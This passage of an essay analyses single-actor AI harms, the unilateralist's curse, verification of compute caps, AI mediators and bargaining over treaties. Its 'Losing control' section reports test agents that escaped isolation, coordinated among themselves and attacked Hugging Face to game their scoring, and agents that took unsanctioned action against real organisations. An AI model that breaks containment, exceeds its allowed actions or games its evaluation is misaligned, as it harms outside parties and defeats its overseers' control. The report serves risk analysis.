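AI could weaken that protection by giving people abilities that used to require training. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, one motivated actor with AI assistance might accomplish what previously took teams of experts. Similarly, in hacking, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Even if the number of people who want to do harm stays the same, more of them can become able to do it.

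### The unilateralist's curse

A single actor can cause harm even with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all care only about the common good. Any one of them can take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Someone will therefore act whenever the highest estimate is positive, and in a large group the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

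Suppose the action's true value is V, and that each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an actor correctly holds back from a harmful action with probability F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ if their errors are independent, so the chance that somebody acts is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the action is worth −1, and the errors in the actors' estimates of its value are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is above 1, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that five actors all hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%. At least one of them therefore takes the action 58% of the time, although none of the five is selfish or biased.

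Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The assumption of independent errors matters a good deal. AI developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.5, where half the variance in each actor's error comes from a source all the actors share.

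| Capable actors | Chance that someone acts, independent errors | Chance that someone acts, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

If the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure for five actors falls to 26%. If their errors were identical, it would be 16%, the same as for one actor. The 58% is therefore probably too high for five laboratories that share most of their evidence. Reducing the number of capable actors lowers the figure in both columns, but lowers it more when their errors are independent.

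Larger harms are less likely to happen this way. If the action were worth −3 instead of −1, at least one of five independent actors would take it only 0.7% of the time, because somebody would have to make a very large error. The curse is therefore most dangerous when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. Releasing a powerful model could be such a case, if the benefits are obvious and experts disagree about whether the chance of disaster is negligible or substantial.

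#### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence or defer to a vote. With five actors whose errors are independent, a majority would approve the action worth −1 only 3% of the time. Voting helps less when errors are correlated. If all five made the same error, the majority would approve it 16% of the time.

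Actors who can't communicate can still require a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, if the true values of possible actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. When four actors use a threshold of 1, at least one takes the action worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they act on any positive estimate. But an action worth +1 then goes ahead 94% of the time, instead of almost always.

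This sort of restraint has precedents. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. But the principle applies only to people who care about the common good and realise that others could take the same action, so it doesn't restrain terrorists. Commercial rivalry also makes it harder to follow, since the most reckless competitor can determine how much risk everyone takes, as Polborn shows in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025).

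The curse also applies when any one party can block something good, so a benefit that needs everyone can fail even if all the parties mean well. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and needs ratification by five governments that make the same kind of independent errors, at least one of them will refuse 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may reflect honest disagreement about the common good as well as national interest.

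#### The historical objection

People who acted against the consensus of their time have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether their principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to welcome unilateral action.

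They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. It is also unclear how much we can learn about catastrophes from the record. Australia survived the introduction of rabbits, but good average results across many recoverable mistakes are weak evidence about a mistake that nobody can undo.

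### Losing control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned from six days on site at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for other ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked. The agents' recorded reasoning indicates that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

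This is good evidence that one actor can cause harm without intending it. Other developers could not have prevented the attack by being careful with their own agents. The incident also affects what counts as one actor. Large destructive projects used to need many people, any of whom might object, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. A company or an individual can now run hundreds of agents at once, and Wijk and colleagues found that these agents did things together that none could have done alone.

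However, the harm was far below Bostrom's threshold, and the evidence has gaps. The data left out a small part of the agents' activity, and the investigators had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

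Better isolation would help prevent incidents like OpenAI's, but according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable. AISI also disclosed that during one of its own cyber tests, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If a government institute that specialises in testing dangerous capabilities can lose control of its agents, less careful organisations probably will too.

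One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The models OpenAI was testing included GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company's later models are clearly better at hacking.

### Whether others can block the effect

AISI measured that difference on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built over five months with a security firm. It is the hardest the institute has made. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

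| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A person using the public version against a real company would face both the safeguards and a security team, and would not have the head start.

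Active defenders could make a large difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' scores on evasion, which presumably matters most when defenders are watching, were almost the same, at 52% and 51%.

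OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly by whether a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both models. Irregular's findings are a reason for some caution about that rating, at least for GPT-6 Astra. The two evaluations probably use different definitions of "hardened".

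Evidence from real attacks is more reassuring. The NCSC reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the agency's view, AI is not making established security practices obsolete, but it gives organisations that neglect the basics less room for error.

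These findings are compatible because the attackers used different tools. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, while AISI tested a pre-release frontier model without safeguards. If open models continue to follow closed ones by four to seven months, ordinary attackers could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. The NCSC's observation about November's attacks may not stay true for long after that. The NCSC responded to the AISI result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

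Partial defences are still worth having. If others could independently block half of all attempts, the chance of harm from the five well-meaning actors would fall from 58% to 34%. But attempts may become very cheap. At $168 each, 4,000 runs cost about $670,000. If the runs were independent, a defence that stopped 99.9% of them would still have a 98% chance of letting at least one through. Repeated attacks on one network would not be independent, since its defenders would notice and adapt, but attacks spread over thousands of organisations might be close to independent.

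Most of those break-ins would harm one organisation, which could eventually restore its systems. For hacking to meet all four premises, a single attack would have to disable something that millions of lives depend on, faster than anyone could repair it. Neither AISI's test nor the attacks seen by the NCSC come close to showing that an attack could do this.

### Harms that add up and harms that need suppliers

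Many AI harms grow with the number of people who cause them. If a thousand criminals use AI for fraud and each steals the same amount, the total loss follows the summation rule, so stopping half of them halves the loss. One who escapes causes only a thousandth of the original damage. Police can therefore do a lot about fraud without stopping every criminal. With a single-actor harm, reducing the number of capable actors from ten to five would lower the risk only from 82% to 58% in the example with independent errors.

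The rise in cyberattacks reported by the NCSC is mostly the combined effect of many actors. So are the systemic risks described in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, such as mass unemployment or the gradual loss of reliable information, which can occur without any single AI system behaving badly. Such harms can still be catastrophic, as in Bostrom's Type-2b cases, but they don't support the claim that one actor is enough.

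Other harms need a whole supply chain. Suppose that a weapon requires several inputs, and let sⱼₖ equal 1 if supplier k of input j will provide it to a dangerous customer, and 0 if not. The customer can build the weapon only if

minⱼ maxₖ sⱼₖ = 1.

The customer needs only one willing supplier for each input, but must find one for every input. The rest of the world can therefore prevent the harm by completely controlling a single essential input, even if all the others are freely available. Control of nuclear materials has worked roughly this way.

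Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA as a service, so that people would not buy their own synthesis machines. Every company would then have to screen its orders, but that is much easier to achieve than restraint by everyone with a capable model. One careless company would still defeat the screening, and so would a cheap machine that let customers make the DNA themselves.

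Hacking with AI requires a capable model and some computing power, but has no physical bottleneck comparable to the one in making biological weapons. Once a model's weights are public, no supplier can deny an attacker access to it. One actor can therefore obtain a dangerous hacking capability more easily than a biological weapon, but a single cyberattack is much less likely to be catastrophic.

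## Benefits that need every party

The other half of the pessimistic argument is about unanimity benefits, which can be lost if a single party doesn't take part. But only a few parties may be needed, and some arrangements that seem to need everyone still do a lot of good without one member.

In September 2026, for example, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel has only two parties but needs both, because it is useless if either government stops answering, and no third country can answer in its place.

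### A test for unanimity

Four questions help to classify a benefit that n parties could produce together:

1. How much of the benefit remains with n − 1 members?
2. Can the missing party undo what the members have gained?
3. Can anyone else supply what the missing party would have supplied?
4. How many parties are still required after leaving out those the others could replace or do without?

Whether a benefit is lost when one party is missing can depend on which party it is. Let B(S) be the benefit when the parties in the set S join, and let N be the full set. Party i is required if B(N without i) = 0, and the benefit needs unanimity only if every party in N is required.

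A party that stays out may fail to help, or it may do damage. For example, a developer that stays out of a shared database of AI accidents withholds its own reports, but the members can still learn from each other's reports. A developer that stays out of a training cap can build the model that the members agreed not to build. The number of required parties doesn't determine whether a benefit needs unanimity, but it strongly affects how likely anyone is to achieve that benefit.

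### Verified limits on training

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the assurance dilemma, the problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word. Verification is supposed to reduce this uncertainty.

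*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing a cap into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, ensuring new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding undeclared existing chips. The required parties differ by task.

Tracking new chips depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can currently replace TSMC or ASML, so both companies and their governments must take part, even if they never train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work today because, in the worst case, governments could halt production at a few factories.

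Checking a monitored data centre requires the consent of the state that hosts it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how the host could prove compliance without giving away its secrets:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
2. The host later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
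3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitments and runs the other side's tests on them.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The tests can also stay secret. A host that knew them could prepare computations that pass while breaking the rules in other ways.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes producing the commitments by recording a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic in and out of the data centre, at its connection to the outside world. Under the scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, inspectors check only random samples of the committed records, using computers with no outside connection. If 1% of the records belong to a forbidden training run, and inspectors would recognise any of them, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detecting the run.

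None of this helps with a data centre that the host never declared. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) distinguishes correctness (whether declared chips are doing what their owner declared) from completeness (whether the declaration covers all the chips that matter). It proposes to check completeness by accounting for electricity use across a national grid. The proposal does not cover power produced off the grid.

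Outsiders can do some of the searching by themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by how much cooperation they require. Satellites and other national technical means need little or none, while inspections need the suspected state's approval. A coalition with one state missing could still see that state's large data centres. It could not reliably find out what the chips inside were computing, which Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods cannot do. Combining methods doesn't solve this if they all depend on the same state's consent.

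#### What is technically ready

Harack and colleagues assess how verifiable different kinds of agreement were in mid-2025, and how verifiable they could become.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
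| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Their optimism about data centres is fairly robust, since it holds even if developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and states use AI for their most secret work. New verification equipment outside the AI chips might take only several months of focused effort to design and install, but new mechanisms on the chips would take years, and it would be very hard to prove that they had no hidden purpose.

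The forecast depends on effort that had only begun by late 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include American, Chinese and other researchers, write that some available mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing.

States that can't wait for verification technology could accept more intrusive inspection instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on access makes an early agreement technically easier but politically harder, because every required party has to open its most sensitive buildings to a rival.

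Incomplete verification can still be worth building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement. It recommends starting with a partial system whose authorities and precedents would let states close the gaps quickly once they had the will. A few countries that practised inspecting one another would gain tested equipment and trained staff, though not the full benefit of a global cap.

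### Frontier training and cheap models

The number of parties a cap requires depends on how low it is. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection is the first of their three tasks to fail as violations require less computing. They measure a hidden site's size in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. The table combines their findings with the time such a site would need for a training run, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a rough figure for the H100.

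| H100 equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 790 years |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the upper limit, a violator would need a very large site, which few actors could build. A classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. This is probably an undercount, but intelligence agencies could still check that many.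 At the lower limit, a violator would need only a container of chips, which would use about as much power as any one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, and a site at the top of that range could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in under ten months. Public information connects 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but about a million chips could still be unaccounted for. Enforcing even a high cap would therefore require good intelligence about existing chips.

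Under the test, a cap on frontier training requires only a few countries, but all of them must join. If the United States or China stayed out, the others would have little reason to accept the cap, the absent country could train the forbidden model, and no other country could consent to inspections on its behalf. A country with no large data centres is hardly needed, provided that chip suppliers can keep it from secretly acquiring a large cluster.

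Cheap open-weight models make it much harder to keep the number of required parties small. Before anyone publishes a dangerous model, only the developers able to train one need to take part. Afterwards, so does everyone with a copy and enough chips to adapt it. One of the proposals would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to adapt an existing model, a threshold 100 chips could reach in a month. Open models have been following closed ones so quickly that the list of required parties may not stay short for long.

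A partial agreement can still help by delaying publication or reducing the number of people who can misuse a model. But no realistic verification system could guarantee that everyone with a copy of a published model was behaving well.

### Confidential inspection by an AI intermediary

Some agreements fail because one party would have to reveal too much to show that it was complying. An AI inspector could help if both parties trusted it. They would agree on its code and the questions it should answer. The inspector would read the first party's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and send both parties its answers and an assessment of how complete its access had been. The system would then delete the records.

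The inspection system requires the inspected party to supply its data and the recipient to accept the answers. Both must also trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Other companies and governments don't have to join, and each extra pair that uses the system benefits without waiting for the rest.

A simple version already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which participants could inspect code and then run it on private data from several organisations. The method depends on hardware that supports secret computation, such as recent Nvidia chips with confidential computing features. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

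Developers have reasons to use verification technology even without a treaty, because they could prove to customers which model was answering them or that nobody was copying the customers' data. An AI inspector for a high-stakes treaty would have to be far more reliable than current systems, since the inspected party might feed it forged records or place it in a fake environment.

Confidential inspection requires every developer to take part only when it is meant to establish something about all of them, such as that none is secretly exceeding a training cap. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If nine pass a perfect inspection and the tenth refuses, the chance falls to 10%. In practice it would be higher, because a developer with something to hide is more likely to refuse. The nine reports are still valuable,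 but they cannot rule out cheating by the tenth developer, and the nine may have wanted that assurance before accepting the cap.

Coordination can fail even when it requires only a few parties. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. The agreement would have required only two companies and no access to state secrets.

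### Mediating a dispute among several parties

A large language model could also act as a mediator. Each party would send it an encrypted statement of the terms it could really accept. The model would run on sealed hardware, search for a settlement within everyone's limits, and propose one if it found it. Otherwise, it would report only that no deal was possible, and the system would delete the statements.

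Each party would have to describe its position honestly, and any party that could block a settlement would have to accept the result. Suppose four countries share a river. If the upstream country stays out and can dam the river, a settlement among the other three may be worthless. If the absent country is downstream and uses little water, the others can settle most of the dispute without it. Three countries take part in both cases, but only the upstream country can undo the others' gains.

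Keeping limits secret is hard because repeated attempts can reveal them. In a negotiation over a price between 0 and 100, a buyer who can submit a new limit after every refusal could find the seller's minimum to within one unit in seven attempts, by halving the range each time. The system would have to restrict repeated attempts. With more than two parties, a single refusal reveals less, because nobody learns who caused it. Some parties will still have a reason to misstate their limits, and a biased model might systematically favour one side.

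The table applies the test to the arrangements discussed so far.

| Arrangement | With one party missing | Can the absentee undo the gain? | Can others replace it? | Required parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Nothing | It can only withhold its own part | No | 2 |
| Cap on frontier training | Little, if a leading power is missing | Yes | No | A few states, developers and chip suppliers |
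| Limits on published, cheap models | Some reduction in risk | Yes, if it can cause a single-actor harm | No | Everyone with a copy and the means to misuse it |
| Confidential inspection | Reports on everyone else | Only if the members need a guarantee about everyone | Sometimes, with another partner | 2 for each inspection |
| Mediation of a dispute | From nothing to nearly everything | Depends on its power to block | Rarely | Those who can block a settlement |

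### The adoption game

Even when the required parties all want a benefit, each may hesitate to join. Suppose joining takes 1 unit of a party's resources, and each party receives 4 units if everyone joins but nothing otherwise. A party that thinks all the others will join with probability p expects a net gain of 4p − 1 units from joining and 0 from staying out, so it should join if p is above 25%.

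This condition is harder to satisfy than it seems, because p is the probability that all the other parties join. If each of n parties independently joins with probability q, then p = qⁿ⁻¹. With ten parties, q⁹ must exceed 0.25, so q must exceed about 86%. In the last column, a party could earn 2 by staying out and pushing ahead with its own AI, which raises the necessary p to 75%.

| Number of parties | Necessary q, no gain from staying out | Necessary q, gain of 2 from staying out |
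|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 87% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% |
| 10 | 86% | 97% |
| 20 | 93% | 98% |

Everyone joining and everyone staying out are both equilibria, as in the weakest-link experiments. If ten parties each believe that each of the others is 80% likely to join, none of them should join, even though all would gain 3 from full membership.

The 86% figure also assumes that governments decide independently. If ten governments always made the same decision, each would need to see only a 25% chance that the others would join. Real governments watch one another, so the necessary q is probably between 25% and 86%. A public commitment by one important government could raise p considerably by changing what several others do.

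Dropping the requirement for unanimity helps less than one might expect. Suppose nine members out of ten are enough and outsiders enjoy the benefit too. Joining then makes a difference only if exactly eight of the other nine join. A party should join only if q, the chance that each other party joins, is between about 77% and 96%. Below that range the arrangement is too likely to fail, and above it the party will probably get the benefit without joining.

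### Joining on condition that others join

The adoption game assumes that a party that joins gives something up even if the arrangement fails. If it gives that up only once everyone has joined, it receives 3 when all the others join and 0 when they don't, so joining can't leave it worse off. A treaty that enters into force only after every required state has ratified it works roughly this way.

Conditional membership can even work in a prisoner's dilemma. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that can act for players who ask them to, but can't force anyone to take part. In an example from Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, two players each earn 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the other 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so without a mediator both earn 1.

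Now suppose a mediator offers to play for anyone who wants it to. If both players delegate their choice, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. The table shows the first player's payoff.

| First player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 | 1 |
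| Delegate | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. A player doesn't have to trust the other to cooperate, because the mediator cooperates only if both have delegated. When both delegate, they are in a mediated equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by leaving the mediator.

A benefit can need every party without putting the first one to join at risk, which considerably weakens the pessimistic argument. Requiring unanimity can also be a deliberate choice. Suppose ten developers can each hold back a dangerous project. Holding back lowers a developer's own payoff by 3 but gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each earns 7, but any one of them could earn 9 by proceeding while the others hold back. A mediator that holds everyone back only if all ten delegate to it removes this temptation,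 because if one developer left, the mediator would hold no one back and that developer would earn 0.

If the mediator acted once eight developers had delegated, the arrangement would still work if two refused, but it would encourage free-riding. In equilibrium, eight developers would delegate and earn 5 each, while the other two would earn 8. Requiring all ten to delegate gives a better result if everyone is willing and a worse one if anyone is not. It also lets each developer hold out for better terms.

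#### What the mediator has to be able to do

The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually favourable case, because the mediator only has to know who has delegated and both players have the same payoffs. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz look for outcomes from which no group of players could all gain by deviating, whatever the other players did. They find that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only game in which a mediator with so little information can achieve such an outcome. In other games, the mediator also has to see what the players who didn't delegate are doing. For an AI agreement, that would require verifying outsiders as well as members.

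Mediation is also harder when the players are unequal. A mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff always exists in symmetric games, but may not exist among rivals with different costs and capabilities. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained AI agents together with a mediator in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained the mediator only to maximise the total payoff, some agents refused to commit, either because the mediator neglected their interests or because they could exploit those who had committed. Adding constraints that protected each agent's incentives solved this problem in their experiments, and longer periods of commitment gave the mediator more power. Governments may find long commitments harder to accept, especially while AI is changing quickly.

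The theory also assumes that delegation is binding, so a player can refuse to delegate but cannot delegate and then secretly defect. A real government could submit its declared data centres to a treaty while training a model in a hidden one. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would earn 6 and the honest member would earn 0. Conditional membership therefore removes the fear of joining alone, but not the fear that another member will cheat.

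A language model that proposes a settlement can't carry out the agreement for the parties, as this kind of mediator can. The closest practical equivalent may be a licensing system in which AI chips stop working unless they receive regular authorisation. If each member government's chips were authorised only while every other member complied, each member's restraint would depend on the others' restraint, as the theory requires. Each government would then have to accept that a system it didn't fully control could shut down its most valuable computers.

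Some costs, such as buying monitoring equipment and negotiating access for inspectors, also come before anyone knows whether the others will join. In the adoption game, let s be the part of the cost that a party can't recover. A party should join if p exceeds s/(3 + s). When s is 0.2, the required p falls from 25% to about 6%, but with ten independent parties, each must still be about 73% likely to join. Even when s is only 0.01, the figure is 53%. Conditional membership therefore works best when few parties are required or almost none of the cost comes up front.

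## The bargaining power of the last required party

Up-front costs also give bargaining power to a required party that has not yet joined. Once the early members have paid, it can ask for a bigger share of the benefit, because they will have wasted their money if it refuses to join.

Not every absent party is bargaining, though. A holdout is a required party that would gain from the terms on offer but delays or refuses, often to get better ones. Another required party may prefer no agreement. For example, a developer that expects to win a race might prefer no training cap if it values keeping its lead more than the extra safety. A free-rider wants the agreement to succeed but would rather not join.

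A final offer would distinguish three kinds of holdout. A party that is only bargaining would accept it, one that prefers no agreement would reject it, and a free-rider would hope that the others went ahead anyway. Free-riding works only if the others can do without that party. In practice, the others may find it hard to tell which kind of holdout they face, because a party that wants better terms has an incentive to act as if it prefers no agreement.

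### Why everyone's consent is expensive

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962, available on Econlib), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyse what it takes to reach agreement. When an exchange needs everyone's agreement, any one person can prevent it, so each person's consent is worth the whole gain, whether there are two people or thirty. If five parties can produce a benefit of 100 only together, each can truthfully say that the others would get nothing without it. Each party's consent is therefore worth 100, although the five have only 100 to divide between them.

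A party that refuses also loses its own share, which gives it some reason to moderate its demands. Buchanan and Tullock think this restraint is stronger in small groups. In a larger group, each member feels less responsible for a failure and is less sure what the others will accept, so it concedes less. They expect the time and effort needed to reach agreement to rise with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate.

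Agreement becomes much easier to reach once the group can do without any particular person, even if the number who must agree stays the same. Getting any 51 people out of 100 to agree is easier than getting a particular 51 to agree, because the organisers can replace a stubborn member with someone else. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn one might try to get the whole value of the project. Under the one-fifth rule, an owner offered some compensation will hesitate to refuse it, since there may not be enough other objectors to block the exception.

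Unanimity does protect people, because under any weaker voting rule some members can impose burdens on others who did not consent, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains. Buchanan and Tullock note that groups with deep differences insist on near-unanimity because they have the most to fear from being outvoted, but bargaining also takes the most time and effort in these groups. The United States and China fit this description well.

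Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that a universal right of consent is impossible, and that people can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. Similarly, a veto over a training cap protects a developer from restraints it doesn't want, but leaves everyone else exposed to that developer's models without being asked for their consent.

### A hold-up among five parties

Suppose five governments can build a monitoring system that is worth 20 to each, but only if all five join. Joining costs each government c, which it can't recover. Four pay and join, and the fifth then asks them for payment in return for joining.

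The first four have already spent their money, so the amount left to divide is the total benefit of 100 minus the fifth party's own cost. If the fifth party takes half of this and the other four share the other half equally, each of the four ends up with

(100 − c)/8 − c.

If joining costs 10, 90 is left to divide, and the fifth party takes 45. It charges each of the other four 8.75, which adds 35 to its own net benefit of 10. The others keep 11.25 each, or 1.25 after their joining cost.

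| Joining cost | Total surplus if all five join | Last party's net gain | Each early joiner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 47.5 | 6.88 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 40 | 44 | −1 |
| 18 | 10 | 41 | −7.75 |

If joining costs 12, each early joiner can expect to lose 1, so nobody starts, even though full membership would create a surplus of 40. Joining early is worthwhile only if the cost is below about 11.1, but the system is worth building at any cost below 20.

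Even a cost of 10 may be too high. The last party earns 36 times as much as each early joiner, so all five would like to be last, and they may wait a long time for someone else to begin. The fourth party could also hold out against the first three. All four know that the fifth will leave them only 45. Subtracting the fourth's cost of 10, which it has not yet incurred, gives 35 to bargain over. If the fourth takes half, the first three get 5.83 each, a net loss of 4.17 each after their costs.

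The parties lose more by waiting if the benefit shrinks. Buchanan and Tullock expect rational parties to reach an efficient agreement eventually, since the gains remain available until they do. But if the system in the example lost 5% of its value every month, then with a cost of 12, ten months of bargaining would use up the whole surplus. A shrinking benefit seems more realistic for an AI agreement, because new models appear every few months.

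The example assumes that the last party bargains hard, with the other four acting together as the opposing side. If it asked only for an equal fifth of what was left, the early joiners would each gain 5.6 after their cost of 12, and the system would get built. Being last lets a party take most of the surplus, but governments that expect to deal with each other again may not do so.

### Naming states and counting them

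The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but any one of 44 listed states can keep it from taking effect. It enters into force 180 days after all of them have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). The drafters listed the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors (Reaching Critical Will, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*).

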